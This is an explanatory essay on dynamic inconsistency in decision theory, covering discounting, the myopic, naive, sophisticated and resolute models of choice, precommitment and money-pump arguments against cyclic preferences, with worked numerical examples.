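# Dynamic inconsistency and exploitability in agents without lasting commitments

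## What an agent can carry from one choice to the next

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with decisions an agent makes one after another. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between options based on its preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists took up the subject in the 1950s to explain why people abandon their savings plans, and philosophers have since used it to test which preferences are rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the basic difficulty is that each choice may look right given what the agent cares about, while the series turns out badly by that same measure. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what the agent carries from one choice to the next.

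### A small decision tree

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses must sail past an island where sirens sing so sweetly that he will want to stay for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* draws his problem as a tree with two choice points and three endings:

```
Node 1
 ├─ have the crew tie him to the mast ──> home, with some humiliation
 └─ sail free ──> Node 2 (hears the sirens)
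                   ├─ stay ──────> life on the island
                   └─ sail on ───> home, no humiliation
```

Each choice point is a node, and the lines that leave it are the options there. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. When chance is involved, the agent chooses between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A plan specifies what to choose at each node that the agent can reach while following it. Ulysses has three plans: being tied to the mast, sailing free and staying with the Sirens, and sailing free and going home. Here, a "turn" is any occasion on which an agent chooses, whether a node in a tree or one exchange in a conversation.

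Before he sails, Ulysses prefers going home free to going home humiliated, and prefers either to life on the island. He knows that the song will change what he wants and that at node 2 he would choose to stay. He therefore has himself tied to the mast and gets his second-best outcome. Some philosophers think he is rational at node 1 but not over the voyage as a whole, because a better sequence of choices was available in the decision tree. The main models of choice (myopic, naive, sophisticated and resolute) disagree about how he should reason at node 1.

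### Four things that may be missing

An agent with stable preferences and firm intentions can still reach a later node without a record of its past options and choices. Suppose a doctor has told a patient to take one pill a day, and she fully intends to do so. She prefers taking one pill to taking two, and two to none. At noon she cannot remember whether she took a pill that morning. She takes one because she would rather risk taking two than none.

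An agent with a perfect memory can still change how it ranks outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice describes someone who wants to save for a decent retirement but who, whenever a chance to save comes near, would rather spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. Suppose she would keep to any savings plan she had adopted, but she has adopted none and decides what to do each payday. On any given day she can rank all her options, but she ranks the uses of June's pay differently in June than she did in January.

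Other agents have a stable ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. The same entry retells a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Abraham may therefore reasonably set out for the mountain, and he may just as reasonably turn back at its foot. But by then he has badly damaged Isaac's trust, and he would have done better never to set out. His ranking did not change on the way and he forgot nothing, but he had left home without settling whether to obey God or save Isaac, which his ranking left open.

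Finally, an agent may lack a disposition to follow a plan it has adopted. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this disposition. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you don't have to drink it to get the money. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. Yet by the afternoon drinking brings nothing except the illness, so a person who always does what she prefers at the time can foresee that she will not drink. She therefore cannot form the intention and doesn't get the money, even though she has a full record and a steady, complete ranking. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be rational to drink, but only someone disposed to go through with it can collect.

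One of these can partly substitute for another. A savings plan makes up for the saver's shifting ranking if she would carry it out, and a decision that Abraham would have stood by could have guided his choices where his values could not. A missing record is harder to replace, because an agent cannot follow a plan if it has no record of adopting it.

### What counts as a commitment

A commitment here is something an agent settles at one turn that shapes what it does at a later turn, beyond the preferences it would have then anyway. A plan that the agent has adopted and is disposed to follow is a commitment. So is a ranking of what matters, or an answer to a previously open question about how options compare, if it carries over to later turns. This second kind can be called an evaluative commitment. A record alone is not a commitment, because it informs the later choice without settling anything.

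Intention is the state closest to commitment. Bratman writes in *Two Faces of Intention* that "we are planning creatures," meaning that people often settle in advance what they will do. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, explains that on Bratman's account, a person who merely desires to see a film tonight may keep wondering whether to go, and may stay at home without anything being wrong with the desire. A person who intends to go has settled the question and will not normally reopen it unless new reasons turn up. Alonso argues that commitment is more stable than this because it survives some new reasons. In his example, you are doodling in a coffee shop for no particular reason, and you stop as soon as your spouse proposes leaving. If you are doodling to avoid being noticed by a tiresome neighbour, you ask your spouse to wait. Alonso explains that you have now endorsed a reason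 and based the intention on it. An intention that gives way to the first new consideration has very little effect on later turns, and an intention amounts to a commitment only to the extent that it holds when the agent would otherwise have chosen differently.

Habit also links earlier conduct to later conduct, but it does not require a decision. A driver who turns towards the office on a Saturday out of habit has not decided to go there. Habits can still help a commitment last. Bratman stresses in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that people often keep an intention out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it. An agent can also predict an action without being committed to it, as Ulysses does when he predicts that he would stay with the sirens.

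The ropes, finally, are an outside constraint that removes the second node from the tree. Milder devices leave the node but change the value of its options, as when the saver joins a workplace scheme that penalizes withdrawals. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, calls all such measures "precommitment". His examples include savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months, although drawing it over nine would have earned him more. Despite the name, a person constrained by these devices needs no commitment of her own. A committed agent could still deviate from her plan but does not. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, gives two possible explanations. Adopting the plan may have brought her later preferences into line with it, or her commitment may override preferences that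 still favor deviating.

### Dynamic inconsistency

Strotz concluded that someone who makes the best plan for future spending, and remains free to reconsider it, will generally not keep to it, even if all his expectations about his future wants and means come true. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent no longer prefers the plan that was best when it was adopted once the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

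For example, an agent might have a choice between 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 13. It discounts hyperbolically, valuing each reward at its amount divided by one plus the number of days left to wait.

| Day of valuation | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/11 = 4.55 | 100/14 = 7.14 | 100 |
| 7 | 50/4 = 12.50 | 100/7 = 14.29 | 100 |
| 8 | 50/3 = 16.67 | 100/6 = 16.67 | equal |
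| 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | 50 |

For the first week the agent plans to wait for the 100, but after day 8 it prefers the 50, even though the rewards, dates and formula haven't changed. The extra wait is always three days, but adding three to a divisor of 11 makes little difference, while adding three to a divisor of 1 quadruples it.

Such a reversal cannot occur under exponential discounting, where each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor k, a number between 0 and 1. On day t, up to day 10, the smaller reward is worth 50 × k^(10−t) and the larger 100 × k^(13−t). The ratio of the second to the first is 2k³, which does not depend on t, so the agent's preference never changes. If k is 0.9, the larger reward is worth 1.458 times the smaller on both day 0 (25.42 against 17.43) and day 10 (72.9 against 50). If k is 0.7, the agent is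 more impatient. The ratio is then 0.686, and the agent prefers the 50 on every day.

Strotz proved in general that if the weight on a future satisfaction depends on its distance from the present, plans stay consistent at all dates only when that weight shrinks at a constant rate. He called this the harmony case. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person dividing his spending between the two years chooses the same division both times. Extra weight attached to a particular date, unlike weight that comes from nearness, does not change as the date approaches. For example, Strotz might value champagne more highly on 26 September because it is his birthday.

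Strotz supposed that most people are born without the constant discount rate that the harmony case requires, and that upbringing teaches them to behave as if they had one. Later experiments cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that in humans and other animals, the values of a small early reward and a large late one often cross, as they do in the table.

An agent that changes its mind because of new evidence is not dynamically inconsistent. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* contrasts two people. One decides on Tuesday that if she buys whisky on Wednesday and feels strongly tempted, she should still leave it until the weekend, but when this happens she drinks it at once. The other thinks on Tuesday that smoking is worth the money, learns on Wednesday that it causes lung cancer, and gives it up. The drinker goes against a decision she made about exactly this situation.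 The smoker's two judgements do not conflict, because on Tuesday she had no view about what to do if she learned this, or might well have agreed that she should then stop. By the same test, Ulysses is dynamically inconsistent, since he foresaw what the song would do to him. An agent that takes the 50 on day 10 because it has just heard that the payer of the 100 is bankrupt is responding to new evidence, as the smoker did.

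### Exploitation

An inconsistent agent frustrates its own plans. Exploitation requires in addition that someone leads the agent to pay for what it could have kept for free, although it knew every offer in advance. Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability gives exact conditions. Let X be a prospect and X⁻ a souring of it, meaning a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, such as X less a small fee. Suppose that:

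- the agent prefers X to X⁻;
- at some node it has one available plan that leads to X and another that leads to X⁻;
- the plan leading to X is the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers;
- the agent knows at that node what decision problem it faces.

The principle then implies that following the plan that leads to X⁻ is irrational. A plan is available if the agent can follow it intentionally. Some philosophers object that a plan is not truly available to an agent that cannot make its later self carry it out. Gustafsson replies that, for the cyclic preferences he discusses, the structure of those preferences is what prevents the agent from carrying out the plan.

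A dealer could use the rewards in the table to exploit someone who holds a claim to the 50. On day 0 he offers to exchange her claim for the claim to the 100, for a fee of 1, and tells her that on day 10 he will offer to reverse the exchange for another 1. By her valuations, the first exchange gains her 2.59 and the second gains her 25, so if she judges each offer separately, she accepts both. She ends up with her original claim to the 50 and has paid 2 in fees. If she had foreseen on day 0 that she would accept the second offer, she would have refused the first, so a reversal of preference does not by itself make an agent exploitable. Exploitation does not require a reversal either. Gustafsson studies money pumps, which are series of offers that exploit an agent through the structure of its preferences, and in the ones he studies those preferences stay fixed throughout.

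Exploitation differs from several similar misfortunes. Rabinowicz describes it as working to the agent's guaranteed disadvantage, whereas a gambler who loses a favourable bet has had bad luck. She preferred the bet to keeping her money, and she might have won. An agent that takes the 50 on day 10 may regret it on day 13, but 50 sooner is not a worse version of 100 later, and no one has profited from the choice by collecting a fee. The person who cannot form the intention to drink the toxin forgoes a gain but loses nothing she had. Abraham does end with a worse version of something he could have had, but no exploiter made him offers he could have turned down. Gustafsson distinguishes giving an exploiter something for nothing from merely choosing a sequence that one likes less than another, because in some problems with infinitely many trades even clearly rational preferences lead to the latter.

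Losing to someone better informed does not count as exploitation either. If a man sells a painting cheaply to a dealer who has recognised the artist, his preferences and reasoning may still be faultless. For this reason Gustafsson does not allow the exploiter to rely on knowledge that the agent lacks, and Rabinowicz's "clever bookie" knows no more than his victim. Under this condition, a salesman who sells the forgetful patient the same box of pills twice has taken advantage of her, but he has exploited her in the strict sense only if she knew at the outset that he would come back and that she would by then have forgotten his first visit.

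## Myopic, naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

How much a preference reversal harms an agent depends on how the agent takes its later choices into account. Strotz described a consumer who never notices that he keeps abandoning his plans, and called him a spendthrift. This consumer follows today's best plan until he next reconsiders, then switches to whatever plan looks best, so his actual spending combines the opening stretches of many plans. A consumer who does notice can precommit, for example by joining a savings scheme with penalties. If he cannot precommit, he can use what Strotz called consistent planning and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow."

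Later writers turned these descriptions into general models of choice. The economist Robert Pollak distinguished naive from sophisticated consumers in 1968, and Peter Hammond extended the distinction to decision trees in 1976. The philosopher Edward McClennen added resolute choice, which he defended in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

### The four models

A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. It compares what it holds now with what the current offer would give it.

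In Gustafsson's definition, a naive chooser considers where each available plan leads, works out which of these prospects it would choose if it could pick among them directly, and takes the first step towards one of them. It does not consider whether it will take the later steps. At the next node, it repeats this procedure with the plans that remain. Some authors also call this model "myopic". Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, applies the word to Strotz's spendthrift, who surveys his whole future and is therefore naive in the sense used here.

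A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices by backward induction and picks the best option given those predictions. It starts at the last nodes, where it has no further choices to predict, and works out what it would prefer there. It then moves back one node, treats each option as leading to the outcome it has just predicted, and repeats this until it reaches the first node. The method relies on separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach from it, so a plan adopted earlier does not by itself give the agent a reason to follow it. Gustafsson traces this principle to McClennen.

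A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and follows it, even at nodes where it would otherwise have chosen differently. Lotito quotes McClennen as saying that such an agent treats its first evaluation "as dispositive of evaluation in the future". A sophisticated chooser instead adjusts its plan to fit the choices it will make later.

In Hammond's example, a man is thinking of trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, and would least like to become an addict. Once he has started, however, he will prefer to continue. As Lotito explains, a naive man starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated man realizes that he would not stop, so he compares addiction with abstinence and never starts. A resolute man starts and then stops as planned. A man who wrongly believes he is resolute also starts, and becomes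 an addict.

### Paying to be bound

The agent from the earlier table can show how much an agent loses under each model. Until day 8, it prefers 100 on day 13 to 50 on day 10. After that, it prefers the 50. Suppose that it will receive the 100 unless it asks for the 50 on day 10. On day 0, a seller offers to remove the option of asking for a fee of 10, deducted from the 100.

```
Node 1 (day 0)
 ├─ bind ──────────> 90 on day 13
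 └─ stay unbound ──> Node 2 (day 10)
                      ├─ take the 50 ──> 50 on day 10
                      └─ wait ─────────> 100 on day 13
```

The myopic chooser sees the seller's offer as 90 in exchange for 100 on the same day, so it refuses. On day 10 it takes 50 immediately, because it values 100 in three days at only 25. It refused on day 0 because it regarded itself as holding the 100. If the arrangement had given it the 50 unless it asked to wait, it would have seen the offer as giving up something worth 4.55 for something worth 6.43, and it would have accepted.

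The naive chooser compares three plans on day 0. Waiting unbound is worth 7.14 and taking the 50 is worth 4.55, as before, while binding is worth 90/14 = 6.43. It intends to wait anyway, so it sees no reason to pay for binding. On day 10 it reconsiders and takes the 50.

The sophisticated chooser first predicts that it will take the 50 at node 2. On day 0, it therefore values staying unbound at 4.55 and binding at 6.43, so it pays the fee and receives 90 on day 13.

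The resolute chooser also refuses to pay, because waiting unbound is the best of the three plans. On day 10 it does not take the 50, although it then values the 50 twice as highly as the 100, and it receives the 100 on day 13. Until day 10 it behaves exactly like the naive chooser.

The seller could have asked the sophisticated chooser for much more. The chooser will accept any fee f that keeps (100 − f)/14 above 50/11, so any fee below 36.36. At a fee of 36, it receives 64 on a day when it could have had 100. The highest acceptable fee falls as day 10 approaches, to 25 on day 5 and 12.50 on day 7. It reaches zero on day 8, when the agent values the two rewards equally, and after that the agent no longer wants to be bound.

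The binding must also hold on day 10, when the agent values its 90 at only 22.50 and would pay to get out. Strotz made a similar point about people who precommit by taking on debts. They can be expected to try to default later, and the precommitment works only because they cannot. If the seller in the example also sold releases on day 10, giving the agent the 50 less a charge of 20, the agent would buy one and end up with 30. A sophisticated chooser who knew this on day 0 would value binding at 30/11 = 2.73 and refuse it. Strotz thought people precommit less often than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open. The agent in the example has no such uncertainty.

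McClennen used this kind of transaction against sophisticated choice. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from his 1990 book, he describes an entrepreneur who charges a sophisticated chooser a modest fee for a service it could perform for itself for free. The fee looks like exploitation, since 90 on day 13 is a soured version of 100 on day 13, but the case differs from those Gustafsson uses against cyclic preferences. In his cases, the agent has the same preferences at every node, so he can blame their structure when it pays for what it could have kept for free. McClennen's agent pays because its preferences on day 10 will differ from those it has on day 0, and the purchase is a good one compared with what it would otherwise have done.

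### The condition that each chooser gives up

McClennen was mainly concerned with reversals caused by attitudes to risk. Lotito works through one of his problems, in which an agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. But when both options are much less likely, it prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. At the first node, the agent can either accept a prospect that pays $2,401 with a probability of 34% and $1 otherwise, or enter a draw. The draw gives it a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a second node, where it chooses between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500.

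At the first node, the most attractive plan is to enter the draw and gamble at the second node, which gives an overall 33% chance of $2,500. The naive chooser enters with this plan but takes the sure money if it reaches the second node. It therefore has a 34% chance of $2,400 and otherwise gets nothing. Whatever happens in the draw, this pays a dollar less than the prospect it turned down. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it would take the sure money, so it accepts the prospect with the extra dollar. The resolute chooser enters and, if it reaches the second node, gambles as planned.

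No agent with these preferences can satisfy all of McClennen's conditions on rational dynamic choice, and each chooser gives up a different one. The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency, because it drops its plan halfway without learning anything unexpected. The resolute chooser gives up separability. It would take the sure $2,400 if offered the second node's two options on their own, but it gambles at that node because of its earlier plan. Lotito cites the economist Mark Machina, who defended such conduct by arguing that a risk the agent has already run still counts, even though the loss did not occur.

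The sophisticated chooser gives up the condition that it should make no difference whether an agent carries out a plan step by step or chooses it once at the start and has a machine do the rest. It would choose the gambling plan if a machine carried it out, but it rejects the plan when it must carry it out itself. In the example with the two rewards, the seller of binding supplies such a machine, and the top price of about 36 is the machine's value to the sophisticated chooser on day 0.

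### When foresight helps and when it hurts

In these trees the sophisticated chooser does better than the naive one, judged by its preferences at the first node. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) showed in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that this is not true of all trees. They represent a task as a network of steps from a start to a goal, with a cost on each step and no way to return to an earlier point. The agent has present bias, so it multiplies the cost of the next step by a number b greater than 1 and counts all later costs at face value. A naive agent believes that its future selves will not have this bias, while a sophisticated agent knows that they will.

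In one example from the literature, a person must finish a report on Thursday, Friday or Saturday, which would take 1, 1.5 or 2.25 units of effort respectively. The person weights immediate effort twice as heavily as future effort (b = 2). On Thursday, working immediately feels like 2 units to the naive agent, so it waits, expecting to do 1.5 units of work on Friday. On Friday, the work feels like 3 units, against 2.25 for Saturday, so the agent waits again and ends up doing 2.25 units. The sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that if it waits, it will not do the work until Saturday. It compares 2 with 2.25 and finishes the report on Thursday.

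If the cost grows by half each day and the naive agent can wait up to ten days, it waits all ten and incurs a cost of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Its costs can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the task. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the network. Its cost can come close to that limit. If Friday were the last day, the sophisticated agent would also put off the report and incur a cost of 1.5 instead of 1, because it is still biased even though it knows about its bias.

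The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose that the bound holds from every later node, and that the agent takes a step that costs c, after which the rest of its route costs L. The best route starts with a step that costs c*, and the rest of it costs L*. If the agent had taken that first step instead, the rest of its route would by assumption have cost at most bL*. Since it preferred its own step, bc + L is no greater than bc* + bL*. Its actual cost, c + L, is no greater than bc + L, and so is at most b times the best cost, c* + L*.

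This guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't underestimate its bias. Suppose that b is 2 but the agent believes it is 1.9, and that the effort a task requires is multiplied by 1.99 each day. Every day, the agent prefers to leave the task until tomorrow and wrongly predicts that it will do the work then. After ten days, the task takes about 974 units of effort instead of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues found that in the worst case such optimists do as badly as fully naive agents, whereas an agent that overestimates its bias as b′ expends at most b′ times the minimum effort. They cite evidence that most people underestimate their bias.

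Accurate foresight can also raise an agent's costs. In their construction, when b is 2, the agent counts immediate costs double. One route requires a payment of 100 now and a small final payment, which is 1 if the agent makes it promptly and 1.9 if it delays. The other route costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent expects to pay promptly, so it counts the cost of the first route as 201 and takes it. It then delays and pays 101.9 in total. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, counts the cost of the first route as 201.9 and chooses the other one. To avoid an extra payment of 0.9, it pays 201.8 in total, nearly twice as much as the naive agent.

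The gap can be far larger when agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs. Suppose that b is again 2 and that an agent may cash in an investment once, on any day from 0 to 10. The investment is worth 1 on day 0 and grows by a factor of 1.9 each day, so it is worth about 613 on day 10. On day 9 the agent would cash in, because it gives an immediate reward double weight and waiting a day would multiply the reward by only 1.9. A sophisticated agent on day 8 predicts this, so it compares cashing in now with cashing in a day later and makes the same choice. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so the sophisticated agent cashes in on day 0 and receives 1. Before day 9, the naive agent expects to hold out until day 10, so it keeps waiting. It cashes in on day 9 and receives about 323.

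In examples of this kind, a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share of the available reward, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of it. The sophisticated agent sees no point in waiting today if it will not wait tomorrow, but a very small commitment can sometimes solve this problem. If the agent could give up the option of collecting on day 9, then on day 8 it would compare double that day's value with 3.61 times that value on day 10. It would therefore wait on day 8 and, knowing this, on every earlier day, and would collect the full 613. More generally, in a network with n nodes (n being larger than b), removing a suitably chosen fraction 2/k of the connections, for any k above 2, guarantees the agent at least 1/nᵏ of the best reward. That guarantee is still weak, but the share no longer shrinks exponentially. Deadlines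 work similarly, by removing the option of acting later.

Foresight also makes it harder for others to motivate an agent. A sophisticated agent never starts a task and abandons it halfway, as a naive agent may, but it may accept a task for one reward and refuse it for a larger one. In one of the paper's examples, b is 2, so immediate costs feel doubled. The first step costs 3, and the agent can then finish immediately for 3 or later for 5. With a reward of 9, the agent knows it would abandon a postponed last step, which would feel like 10 when the time came, so it would finish promptly. The task feels like 6 + 3 = 9 from the start, and the agent accepts it. With a reward of 10, the agent would complete a postponed last step. It would therefore postpone that step, because 5 later seems better than 3 now, which feels like 6. The task now feels like 6 + 5 = 11 from the start, and the agent refuses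 it. At a reward of 11 it accepts again.

### Who saves more

*Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) tests whether people who overvalue the present would save more if they understood this about themselves. If they would, governments could encourage saving by making people aware of their inconsistency. In the paper's model, a person divides a fixed sum over a limited number of periods. The naive and sophisticated versions of the person have identical preferences, including a number θ (theta) that measures how much the person dislikes uneven spending over time. The utility of spending c in a period is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or the logarithm of c when θ is 1.

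They proved that the sophisticated person saves more than the naive one if θ is above 1 and less if it is below 1. When θ is exactly 1, the two save the same, as Pollak had already shown in 1968. These results hold for any pattern of discounting that produces dynamic inconsistency, even one that overvalues the future. The discounting affects how large the difference is, but never who saves more. For example, with three periods, and with each person giving all later periods half the weight of the current one, their formulas give these savings in the first period:

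| θ | Naive person saves | Sophisticated person saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 58.9% |

A sophisticated person knows that her next self will overspend. This gives her a reason to spend more now, since her next self would waste part of what she saved, but also a reason to save more, since otherwise too little will be left for the last period. The second reason is stronger when she strongly dislikes uneven spending. Groneck and colleagues regard this common explanation as incomplete because it covers only the sophisticated person, while the naive person's spending also responds to the discounting. Their proof compares the two responses directly.

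Published estimates of θ range from about 0.5 to 2, so they do not settle whether naive or sophisticated people save more in practice. In a lifetime simulation with θ at 2, the sophisticated person spent 0.8% less than the naive one at the start of adult life and 1.4% more at the end. With θ at 0.5, the differences were very large. The rule can fail when people face uncertain wages or limits on borrowing. The amount a person saves then affects what fraction of it her next self will spend, and only the sophisticated person takes this into account.

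### What each model demands

A myopic chooser needs to know only what it holds and what the current offer would give it. A naive chooser also needs a view of the remaining tree, but it doesn't need its old plans because it makes a new one at every node. A sophisticated chooser needs an accurate forecast of its own later preferences, and the agent that took its bias to be 1.9 instead of 2 shows that a small error can cause a large loss. It does not have to remember its plan, since it would work out the same choice again at each node. Nor does it need self-control, because it never plans to do anything it won't want to do when the time comes. It does need someone to sell it a binding device. Without the seller, the sophisticated chooser in the example would take the 50 on day 10 just as the naive one does, and would differ only in having known this from the start.

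A resolute chooser does not need the seller, but it must remember its plan and be disposed to carry it out. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* points out that McClennen's concept of commitment presupposes the more basic capacities of evaluation and memory. Firm resolve does not help the forgetful patient with the pills. The resolute chooser must also leave the 50 alone on day 10, when it would otherwise prefer to take it.

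| Model | Memory | Foresight | Self-control | Ends with | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Only what it holds now | None | None | 50 on day 10 | Nothing |
| Naive | None of earlier plans | Where each plan leads | None | 50 on day 10 | Nothing |
| Sophisticated | None of earlier plans | Where each plan leads, and its own later choices | None, if it can buy binding | 90 on day 13 | 10, and up to about 36 if asked |
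| Resolute | The plan it adopted | Where each plan leads | Enough to refuse the 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 | Nothing |

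## How a series of offers can drain an agent

### Two trades against a shifting preference

With just two trades, a dealer can take money from an agent whose preference reverses over time. In the earlier example, a woman paid to swap her claim to the 50 for the claim to the 100, then paid again to swap back. Reversals like hers are common. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes a 1995 experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein in which 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both drew nearer. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a consumer whose tastes change is in general vulnerable to such trades.

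Both myopic and naive choosers lose by making the two trades. The woman in the example was myopic, but she would have done no better if she had been naive. A naive chooser in her position would compare three plans on day 0. Keeping the 50 would be worth 4.55 to her, exchanging once would be worth 7.14 − 1 = 6.14, and exchanging twice would be worth only 3.45. She would make the first exchange intending to stop there, but on day 10 she would make the second. The dealer could have charged her up to 27.59 in total, more than half of what her claim pays. He would then have to wait for a new pair of rewards, because her preference reverses only once for each pair.

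If she is sophisticated, she refuses the first exchange, even if the dealer repeats the offer every day, because she already holds the 50 and knows she will want it on day 10. He can get money from her only if she starts with the claim to the 100 instead. Suppose she does, and he plans to offer her the 50 for it on day 10. She knows that she would accept, so on day 0 she will pay him to stay away. As in the earlier example, he is selling her a way to bind herself, but here he is also the source of the temptation. She pays to keep the 100, which she could have kept for free by turning him down on day 10.

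### Preferences that run in a circle

Some agents pay for what they already have even though their preferences never change. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave the first example, which they credit to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs:

- A: a full professorship that pays $5,000
- B: an associate professorship that pays $5,500
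- C: an assistant professorship that pays $6,000

Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the extra prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Such preferences are called cyclic. Davidson and colleagues argued that they make a rational choice impossible, since whichever job Mr. S. takes, there is another he prefers. In their story, the department head lets Mr. S. move from C to B for $25 and from B to A for another $25. As Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the department head points out that Mr. S. would rather have C and offers to arrange that move too.

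Cyclic preferences can arise from ordinary ways of comparing things. Gustafsson imagines someone who takes the smaller amount of sugar in her coffee whenever she tastes no difference. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), explains that cycles arise easily when people compare options two at a time and in several respects. Someone who always prefers the option that is better in more respects can have cyclic preferences over a hundred options, where each is better than the one before it in 99 of 100 respects and the first is better than the last in 99.

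### The standard pump

Gustafsson retells the story of the three jobs with a dean who takes bribes and a candidate who already has contract A. In the simplest version, the candidate pays only for the last trade, which leaves her with A⁻, contract A less a $20 bribe. She still prefers A⁻ to B.

```
Node 1 (holds A)
 ├─ refuse ──────────> A
 └─ trade A for C ──> Node 2
                       ├─ refuse ──────────> C
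                       └─ trade C for B ──> Node 3

├─ refuse ───────────> B

└─ trade B for A⁻ ──> A⁻
```

A myopic candidate accepts all three trades, since each gives her something she prefers to what she holds. She ends up paying for a contract she could have kept for free.

A naive candidate first has to pick a plan, which is difficult because for each of the four endings there is another that she prefers. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an ending only if she prefers some other ending both to it and to every ending she ranks below it. The rule excludes A⁻, because she prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only ending she ranks below A⁻. She may still aim for B and accept the first two trades. At node 3 she can no longer get A, so she compares only B and A⁻, and she pays to get A⁻.

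A sophisticated candidate reasons backward from node 3, where she would choose A⁻ over B. At node 2, trading would lead to A⁻ and refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse. At node 1, trading leads to C and refusing leaves her with A. She prefers job C to job A, so she makes this one trade and stops. Rabinowicz shows that a sophisticated chooser is equally safe with more options and more rounds, as long as a refusal ends the offers. She knows where the first trade will lead, and would make it only if she preferred that outcome to what she has.

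### An exploiter who keeps coming back

Rabinowicz and McClennen had both concluded that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences. Then, in the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that works in spite of it. The exploiter makes three offers whatever happens, and if the agent refuses one, he repeats it. The candidate's final contract then depends only on how many offers she accepts:

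| Offers accepted | Ends with |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A⁻ |

She would accept the last offer whatever she had done before, because it gives her something she prefers to what she holds and no offers follow it. She takes this into account when she considers the second offer. If she has accepted the first, accepting the second will bring her total to three and leave her with A⁻, while refusing it will keep her total at two and leave her with B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she accepts. If she has refused the first, accepting the second will bring her total to two and leave her with B, while refusing it will keep her total at one and leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she accepts again. When the first offer comes, therefore, she expects to accept the other two whatever she does now. Accepting it leads to A⁻ and refusing it leads to B, so she accepts all three offers and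 ends up paying for the contract she started with.

In the standard pump she could protect herself by refusing, but here a refusal leaves her one step further back in the circle, with something she likes less. The same reasoning works for any number of offers. In Rabinowicz's original version every trade carries a fee, so thirty offers at $20 each would take the candidate around the circle ten times and cost her $600, provided that the mounting cost never reversed any of her preferences. Sobel (2001) remarks in *Money Pumps* that this pump ruins a character called George just because he reasons by backward induction. But a myopic chooser also accepts all three offers, so reasoning less would not have saved him.

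### Trust after a mistake

Backward induction implies that the candidate should accept the first offer. To reach that conclusion, she has to predict what she would do after refusing it, and refusing would itself go against backward induction. Critics object that someone who has just chosen irrationally has reason to doubt that she will choose rationally next time.

Gustafsson shows how this doubt can stop the pump that uses repeated offers. Suppose the candidate expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would irrationally refuse the other two and be left with C, but that if she refused it, she would accept the other two and get B. She prefers B to C, so she rationally refuses the first offer and ends up with B without paying anything. Accepting the first offer would be irrational, and she predicts further irrational behavior only if she accepts it. She can therefore hold these expectations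 and still trust herself to choose rationally as long as she has not yet chosen irrationally.

Rabinowicz suggested that in a short series of offers, an agent who firmly trusts her own reasoning could explain away a wrong move as an isolated mistake. Dougherty replies in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that not every agent trusts her reasoning so firmly, and that two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence.

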